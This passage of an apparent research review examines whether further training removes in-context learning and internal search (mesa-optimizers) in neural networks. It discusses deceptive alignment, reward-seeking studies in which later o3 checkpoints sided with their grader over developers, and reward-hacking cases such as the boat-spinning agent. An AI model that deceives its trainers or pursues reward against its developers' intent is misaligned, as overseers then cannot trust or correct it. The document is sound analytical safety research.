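A is the error left in learning the in-context strategy, and B is the error left in learning the hybrid. The constant μ represents the disadvantage that in-context learning has even when the network has learned it perfectly. C grows when the network holds both strategies at once, and k sets how much that costs. If μ is 0.1 and we ignore the last term, the loss changes like this:

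| Stage | A | B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither strategy learned | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| In-context learning only | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hybrid only | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In-context learning removes most of the loss, but the remaining 0.1 still pushes the network towards the hybrid. As the hybrid develops, the kC term penalizes keeping both strategies, so in-context learning fades. If μ were 0, in-context learning would bring the loss to zero, and training would not replace it with the hybrid.

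This suggested a way to make in-context learning last. The network originally had to match two different drawings of the same character, which is harder than matching a character to a label that never varies. The researchers changed the training data to make the example in the prompt the same drawing as the one to label. In-context learning then persisted, even though the labels were still fixed and the network could still have learned the hybrid.

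The change also worked in a 12-layer network like those in the 2023 experiments. The evidence there is less complete, because in-context learning had only partly faded in the comparison network when training ended.

### Stable tasks and reliable examples

*An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) compares the two strategies to two ways organisms adapt. A water flea grows a protective helmet when it detects chemicals from predators, much as a network adjusts to its prompt. If conditions stay the same for many generations, evolution can instead fix a trait in the genes. The comparison suggests that networks should rely on the prompt when tasks change and the examples are reliable, and on their weights when tasks stay the same.

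To test this, Ku and colleagues gave each of 1,623 characters a label of 0 or 1. They varied stability, the probability that a character kept its label from one training step to the next, and reliability, the probability that a label in the prompt was correct. Perfect stability corresponds to consistent mapping. At 50% stability, each label is random at every step, which is closer to varied mapping.

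They measured each network's strategy with prompts from a task unrelated to the one in training:

preference for context = E_weights / (E_context + E_weights)

E_context is the network's error if we count the prompt's answer as correct, and E_weights is its error if we count the current training answer as correct instead. If these errors are 0.2 and 1.8, the score is 1.8/2 = 0.9, so the network relies mostly on the prompt. If the errors are swapped, the score is 0.1.

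The reliability of the examples in the prompt mattered most unless labels were very stable. Even when a label flipped only about once every 40 steps, networks with reliable examples used the prompt. Each step contained 128 prompts, so a network would have to label a given character only about three times between flips and would have little opportunity to memorize its label. When the labels never changed, networks typically began with in-context learning and gradually shifted to relying on labels stored in their weights.

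But when the examples were also perfectly reliable, the networks still relied mainly on the prompt at the end of training. So stability alone doesn't always remove a flexible strategy. Ku and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may take almost no resources to maintain, or that memorizing so many labels may be too difficult.

This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which in-context learning faded even though the labels in the training prompts were always correct. The length of training may explain part of the difference. Ku and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps, or 6.4 million prompts, while the shift in Singh and colleagues' two-layer network continued until about 20 million. Ku and colleagues also made smaller weight updates as training went on. Their networks might have switched eventually, but the tasks and networks in the two studies differed too much for us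 to be sure.

The order of the strategies can also reverse. In a second task, each prompt gave ten points on a wave, and the network had to predict the height of another point. The wave changed gradually during training. Networks first relied on a wave stored in their weights and only later learned to use the points in the prompt.

Ku and colleagues explain both orders by how hard each strategy is to learn. A single wave is easy to store, but fitting a curve to ten points takes a complicated circuit. In the character task, copying a label is easier than memorizing 1,623 characters. The researchers measured the difficulty of each strategy by adding up the loss over training under conditions that strongly favored it. In both tasks, the network learned the easier strategy first. When they cut the number of characters to 100, which made memorizing easier, the network relied on its weights first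 and switched to the prompt later.

A flexible strategy therefore comes first only when it is easier to acquire. It nearly always is for an adult in a psychology experiment, who already knows how to follow instructions, but the networks had to learn how to use a prompt.

### More varied tasks slow the fading

A network can memorize all its training tasks if there are only a few, but this gets harder as the number grows. In 2023, Raventós and colleagues reported that networks learning to fit straight-line relationships from examples handled only the tasks they had seen unless the number of training tasks exceeded a threshold. Above it, they learned a general method that also worked on new tasks.

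Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied how in-context learning depends on the length of training. In one of their tasks, the network predicts the color of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the earlier draws. Suppose training used only two urns, one with 80% red balls and the other with 20%. After six red balls and four blue, the first urn is 16 times as likely as the second, so a network that has memorized the two urns predicts red with a probability of 76%. A general method that starts by treating every proportion of red as equally likely predicts 58%. Memorizing gives better predictions for the two training urns, but the general method is better for a new urn that is 60% red.

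Wurgaft and colleagues model the balance between the two as

log odds of memorizing = gN^(1−a)ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better memorizing does on the training tasks, and ΔK is how much more complex it is. The constants g and a describe how quickly the network learns. Early on, the first term is small, so the simpler general method wins. As N grows, the advantage in accuracy eventually outweighs the complexity. The two are equal when

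N = [ΔK/(gΔL)]^(1/(1−a))

If a is 0.5, the exponent is 2. If adding tasks doubles ΔK and halves ΔL, the ratio becomes four times as large, so the switch happens after 16 times as much training. If there are so many tasks that both methods give nearly the same predictions, ΔL approaches zero and the general method could last through any realistic amount of training.

With only three fitted constants, the model predicted the networks' outputs closely, explaining an average of 97% of the variation in the straight-line task. Its measure of complexity was less certain; the researchers estimated it by compressing code and data for each method. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks slowly drifted towards memorizing even with many tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues had thought that above the threshold, more training only brought a network closer to the general method. The threshold may therefore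 depend partly on when researchers stop training. Varied tasks, which also feature in arguments about when mesa-optimizers form, may delay the fading without preventing it.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers another explanation, in which the network is learning to memorize all along. The partly learned solution happens to resemble the general method, so the network generalizes for a while before it memorizes.

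How much in-context learning a network keeps also depends on its design. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that networks that gained layers during training, or used the same layers repeatedly, kept more in-context learning than an ordinary 12-layer network. In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built networks that process the examples separately from the item to label, and these networks could do both kinds of learning well. The two strategies therefore compete partly because they share representations, as Musslick and colleagues proposed for human tasks that interfere with each other.

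### How close is the comparison with people?

*Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) compares in-context learning to working memory and in-weights learning to changes in the connections between neurons. An earlier version, *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (2024), lists controlled and automatic processing among the distinctions psychologists have used to explain these two kinds of human learning.

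They propose that solving a task in context slows learning in the weights, because standard training changes weights in response to errors. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 60%, the training signal for that label is proportional to 0.40. At 99%, it is proportional to only 0.01.

To test this, the researchers trained networks to find the locations of colored animals from examples, and randomly blocked attention to some of the examples. The networks learned more slowly and made more errors, but remembered the locations better when later tested without examples. Similarly, people learn quickly when they can hold everything in working memory, but remember less afterwards than when the task overloads it. In Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025), Frank says this is because errors prompt the brain to update long-term memory.

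This helps explain why identical drawings and perfectly reliable examples preserved in-context learning, since they left fewer errors to drive learning in the weights. But it differs from Ashby's theory, in which correct responses strengthen the direct route even if the person was already certain of the answer.

In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025) gave people and transformers the same kind of task. People saw seven images and seven numbers in a ring, and had to give the number that belonged to one of the images. The correct number was always three steps clockwise from the image, so people could discover this rule or memorize each image's number. The table shows how accurate people were afterwards, compared with about 10% for guessing.

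| Training images | New images, using the rule | Old images, from memory |
|---|---|---|
| All equally common | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| A few very common | 17.0% | 97.4% |

Transformers showed almost the same pattern, but they differed from people when the first half of training used varied images and the second half used mostly repeated ones. Transformers lost the rule as they memorized the repeated images. People trained in this order used the rule better than people trained in the opposite order, and remembered the images equally well.

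This suggests that people can add a stored response without losing the flexible strategy. But the training was short, and the researchers compared different groups at the end, so we can't tell whether individuals lost some of their ability to use the rule. Also, the transformers lost their flexible strategy after the data changed, which isn't quite the same as the strategy fading while the data stay the same.

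### In-context learning without search

Most of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks. Singh and colleagues found the same fading in 2023 when they replaced the drawings with word representations from a language model, but that task was artificial too. Large language models can keep in-context learning through ordinary training, perhaps partly because ordinary text contains many different tasks. Russin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could work out the locations of new colored animals from nine examples.

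In-context learning also doesn't have to involve search. The two-layer circuit finds a matching example and copies its label without comparing possible answers. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) found that one-layer transformers can learn to classify items by a method that closely resembles one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. This works like a vote in which examples more similar to the new item count for more. If one example of class A has a weight of 0.6 and two examples of class B have weights of 0.3 and 0.1, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

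This is optimization in a limited sense, because the step would reduce errors on the examples. But the network takes only one step and doesn't try alternatives. When in-context learning fades in a network like this, training may be replacing one direct way of producing an answer with another, rather than replacing a search.

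## Would further training remove an internal optimizer?

Further training would probably remove an internal optimizer only if training penalizes the search or the search interferes with a better strategy. Otherwise, more training may just add learned heuristics and leave the search in place. Most of the arguments are theoretical, because researchers have found few trained networks that clearly search.

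### Mesa-optimizers and why they matter

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights that lower the training loss. The paper calls it the base optimizer and its objective the base objective. If the trained network also searches in this way, it is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is the mesa-objective. "Mesa" comes from the Greek for "below" and is used as the opposite of "meta".

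A system can achieve something reliably without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it was the cap's designer who searched for a way to do that. Similarly, a network could play a game well by using heuristics that gradient descent found, without running a search itself. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a separate agent inside it.

Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Training adjusts a network based on its outputs, so it can't separate two objectives that lead to the same outputs. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training is red. The agent could learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would earn the same reward either way. If the doors are later blue and the maze contains red objects, an agent that looks for red things will skillfully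 navigate to those objects instead of the doors.

A stored route would probably just fail in a new maze, but a search process can find new ways to reach its objective, which makes a wrong objective more dangerous in unfamiliar situations. Hubinger and colleagues also worry about deceptive alignment, in which a capable mesa-optimizer behaves well during training to avoid being changed, then pursues its own objective. If more training reliably turned search into heuristics, these risks would shrink without anyone having to find or correct the objective.

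### Dividing the work between training and run time

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to predict when training will produce a mesa-optimizer. They treat finding a good action as a process of elimination and measure it in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. Choosing one plan out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. The base optimizer can do this work during training by tuning heuristics, or the network can do it at run time by searching.

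The AI researcher Beren Millidge calls these amortized and direct optimization. A direct optimizer can improve its answer by spending more time on a problem, but a fixed learned function can't. If the objective changes, a direct optimizer can search for the new one straight away, whereas an amortized policy has to learn new responses. Outcome devaluation experiments use the same difference to test for habits in animals.

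In the model, a network faces N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. The base optimizer has P bits of effort to spend, roughly in proportion to the length of training. It uses f(x) of them to produce a network that can do x bits of search at run time, and spends the rest on tuning heuristics. It has to divide this tuning among the N situations, but the network can apply all x bits of search to whichever situation it is in. The total for each situation is

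(P − f(x))/N + x

The model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total as large as possible.

The model does not specify f(x). If f(x) = x², for example, each extra bit of search is harder to build than the last. A small increase in x then reduces tuning by 2x/N times the search it adds, so the gain and loss balance when x = N/2.

| Training effort (P) | Situations (N) | Bits of search (x) | Bits of tuning per situation | Search's share of the total |
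|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 75 | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 50 | 9,975 | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 750 | 40% |

More variety favors search because the base optimizer has to spread its tuning across more situations. With 100 situations, training for a hundred times as long cuts search's share from 40% to 0.5%, but the network still does 50 bits of search. The fall in share depends on keeping the same 100 situations. The last row has 1,000, and search's share is back to 40%. With this f(x), variety only has to grow with the square root of training effort to keep search's share the same.

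In this model, longer training shrinks the optimizer's share of the work, but only a run-time penalty on search can remove it. If each bit of search carries a penalty of 0.5, the best x for 100 situations falls from 50 to 25, and doubling the number of situations would make up for the drop. A penalty of 1 cancels each bit's contribution, so the best x is 0 no matter how varied the situations are.

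Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and acknowledge that its assumptions are questionable. One assumption is that f(x), the optimization needed to build a search process, hardly depends on N, the number of situations, because the same general procedure works in all of them. But search also requires knowledge of what the options are, where they lead and how good the results would be. Leela's search, for example, depends on a network's learned predictions of who will win. If every new situation requires more of this knowledge, f(x) should grow with N. With f(x) = Nx²/100, the best x is 50 no matter how many situations there are, so variety no longer favors search.

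The model also treats every bit as equally valuable. If each situation needs only 500 bits of work, a network with 9,975 bits of tuned heuristics doesn't need its search. Even then, removing the search during further training would bring no benefit unless keeping it had some drawback. The model describes how to divide effort before anything has been learned, and this network has already learned to search.

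### Short programs and fast programs

Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for simple networks to make search more likely, and a preference for fast ones to make heuristics more likely. For example, a network might be trained to solve a single maze with 10,000 junctions and two options at each. Listing every turn takes 10,000 bits, while a general maze-solving program might take only 2,000. Training that favors short descriptions could therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one.

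A preference for short descriptions may favor heuristics for the regular parts of a task and search for the rest. A simple rule is the shortest description only when behavior is mostly regular. If the correct turns follow no simple pattern, a method for finding them can be shorter than a list of them. This may explain the apparent conflict with Moskovitz and colleagues, who argued that a preference for short descriptions produces habits.

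Following a stored list is faster than solving a maze, so a time penalty should push the base optimizer to work out answers in advance. Hubinger and colleagues use this idea to speculate about Boolean circuits, which are sets of logic gates connected without loops. They conjecture that a circuit can't be a mesa-optimizer if it solves its problem with the fewest possible gates or the shortest possible chain of gates from input to output.

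Evan Hubinger later argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that such a circuit could still be unsafe, because some tasks require learning. One example is classifying an image using training data supplied with it. For a few such tasks, the smallest circuit could store all the answers in a table. But each new task makes the table larger, while a general learning procedure stays the same size. If each stored task needed 100 gates and the learning procedure needed a million, the learning procedure would be smaller for more than 10,000 tasks.

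The smallest circuit would then search for a good model each time it got a new task. Keeping the circuit small wouldn't ensure that the models it found were small, fast or safe. Hubinger concludes that time penalties might help with safety but can't guarantee it.

A commenter on the post doubted that the fastest program would search at all, arguing that the pressure to remove unnecessary computation should also replace the search with its result. A program with several tasks could identify the one it faced and run the best policy for it. Hubinger replied that this becomes impractical when there are too many possible tasks, as when the program must find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. The commenter agreed that a table of answers wouldn't work there, but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to be faster than search.

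The formal proof doesn't settle this disagreement because, as another commenter noted, it never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks behaves deceptively on one of them, we can combine the tasks into a single task with the same problem. The claim that the smallest circuit would search rests on the informal argument about learning.

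Whether further training would remove an internal optimizer probably depends on the task. Many real problems have patterns that heuristics can use, and chess networks can play well without search. Recovering a password from a secure hash has no useful pattern, so a program has to keep trying candidates however long it trains. For tasks between these extremes, the outcome depends on how often similar problems recur, as in the break-even calculation.

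Gradient descent also changes weights in small steps rather than going straight to the smallest or fastest solution. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it can miss a very good design if similar designs perform badly. This could prevent a search process from forming, but it could also protect an existing one. If weakening the search makes the network worse before its heuristics are good enough to take over, gradient descent may never remove the search.

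### What reinforcement learning selects for

Reinforcement learning makes responses more likely when they earn more reward, whether or not the reward targets the way the model produced them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the resulting change in any trait follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

change in trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

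Here s measures how much of the trait a response shows, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies the response's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if responses with more of the trait become more likely. E is the average over responses, and Δs is the change in the trait score of the same response.

In a made-up example, 20% of a model's answers contain written reasoning that compares several options. These answers have an s of 1, and the rest have an s of 0. If an update multiplies the probability of each answer with a comparison by 1.1 and of each other answer by 0.975, the share with comparisons rises to 22%. The covariance between s and the multiplier is 0.02, which accounts for the whole change. If both kinds of answer earned the same reward, we would expect no consistent change. Search would therefore tend to stay after it became unnecessary, but would become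 rarer if it lowered the reward.

Search inside the network is harder to track. A model could find an answer by searching before an update and give the same answer from memory afterward. If the answer's probability did not change, the covariance would be zero, and the second term would have to account for the loss of search. Soubki and colleagues kept that term at zero in their experiments by measuring traits visible in the responses, or by freezing the part of the network where they measured an internal trait. Their results therefore apply more directly to written reasoning than to search inside the network.

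*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study how varied training affects reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would earn reward and then acting on it. A reward-seeking model isn't necessarily a mesa-optimizer, since it might consider only one action. But like search, reward-seeking can work in many environments, and it competes with heuristics that work in only one.

The argument depends on transfer between environments. Suppose there are 1,000 units of training, and practice in one environment improves a general strategy in every other environment by a tenth as much. A local heuristic improves only where the model practices it. If all the training is in one environment, each strategy gets 1,000 units of practice there. If it is spread evenly over 100 environments, each local heuristic gets 10 units. The general strategy gets 10 units in each environment plus the equivalent of 99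 from practice in the others, for a total of 109. The same division of training favors search in Hubinger and colleagues' model.

In the toy model, greater variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first. This result assumes that reward-seeking is advantageous on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills do. The post describes many of its assumptions as unrealistic. A commenter added that if reward-seeking works only by drawing on local skills, it may be easier to keep improving those skills.

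*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several reinforcement-learning setups. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. This makes it less likely that training would reduce a model to a collection of narrow heuristics, but it doesn't show that the surviving strategies involve search.

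Experiments on whether longer reinforcement learning makes language models seek reward more have had mixed results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run. Each version was taught that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run sided with the grader more often, so in this case a general motive grew stronger with training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the effect. Neither experiment measured whether the models searched internally.

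### How far the comparison with the brain goes

The frontoparietal control regions aren't known to be optimizers, and some of the tasks that engage them don't require people to compare options against a goal. In Mohr and colleagues' experiment, people only had to follow instructions, so practice may have had no search to remove. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated people's search directly, in a board game, and found that it became deeper with practice.

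People also practice many different things, which keeps their control regions in use, whereas a network trained on one narrow task may never need its general abilities again. Language models are closer to people because they learn from many kinds of text and tasks. Varied practice can affect how even a fixed task is performed, since the rats that practiced changing sequences still needed their motor cortex for a sequence that never changed.

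Another difference is that people gain speed and spare capacity when automatic processing replaces controlled processing, while a standard network does the same amount of computation on every forward pass, which is one run of an input through its layers. Leela's network uses all 15 layers for both a familiar opening and a difficult sacrifice, so it wouldn't finish any sooner if it could recall the right move by the third layer. Ordinary training therefore doesn't directly penalize searching within a forward pass.

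Training could still remove search indirectly if the search uses parts of the network that could do something more useful. In-context learning faded in Singh and colleagues' small network, even though training didn't penalize run time, because a slightly better strategy needed some of the same attention heads. A mesa-optimizer could disappear in the same way. But that network was copying labels from its prompt, and a search process might not share as many parts with the heuristics that compete with it.

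Each additional word of written reasoning requires more forward passes, and developers can also penalize its length during training. For example, they might give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtract 0.0001 for each word of reasoning. If 2,000 words of reasoning raise accuracy from 60% to 90%, the higher accuracy adds 0.3 to the average reward and the length penalty subtracts 0.2, so reasoning is worthwhile. After more training, the model might get 80% right without reasoning and 95% with it. The higher accuracy now adds only 0.15 and the penalty still subtracts 0.2, so training should start to remove the reasoning.

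In this example, removing reasoning takes both longer training and the run-time penalty. Reasoning would still add 0.15 after the extra training, so it would stay if there were no penalty, and without the extra training the model would still need it. Hubinger and colleagues' model doesn't capture this combined effect because it holds the value of each bit of search fixed, no matter how good the heuristics are. The example is closer to Keramati and colleagues' account of habit, in which an animal stops planning once the likely gain no longer justifies the time. *Physics of RL* explicitly sets length penalties aside when it argues that reward-seeking is always an advantage in reinforcement learning.

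A length penalty acts only on the reasoning that a model writes down. The model could stop writing out its comparisons because it learned a heuristic, or because it learned to make some of the same comparisons within its forward passes. Shorter reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model has stopped searching.

### Wrong objectives without search

Even if training did remove the search, the network could still pursue the wrong objective. After enough mazes, training might replace the route-finding of the agent that looks for red things with a simple heuristic, "move toward red". The agent would no longer compare routes, but it would still head for red objects when the doors were blue. Similarly, a rat can keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, even though the response no longer serves its purpose.

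Heuristics can also be wrong when no search came before them. Højmark and colleagues cite an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the well-known example of an agent that earned a high reward by spinning a boat in a way its designers hadn't intended. Meinke points out that the agent had no concept of a reward model, so it couldn't have been reasoning about how to earn reward.

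Soubki and colleagues produced this kind of error deliberately. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on arithmetic problems with four answer choices. Each problem came with a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Following a suggestion that is right half the time earns twice as much reward as guessing and requires no search.

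Replacing search with heuristics would probably still reduce some risks. A network that only moves toward red may get stuck behind a wall, while one that searches could find a way around it. But heuristics can cover a wide range of situations, as the grandmaster-level chess network trained on Stockfish's estimates shows. A wrong objective may also be harder to find and correct once it is spread across many learned responses, because researchers would have no single representation of the goal to inspect or change.

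Further training corrects these errors only if they lower the reward. As long as every door is red, "move toward red" works perfectly, and more training on the same mazes would only make that rule more reliable. To correct it, the developers would have to include mazes with doors of other colors.
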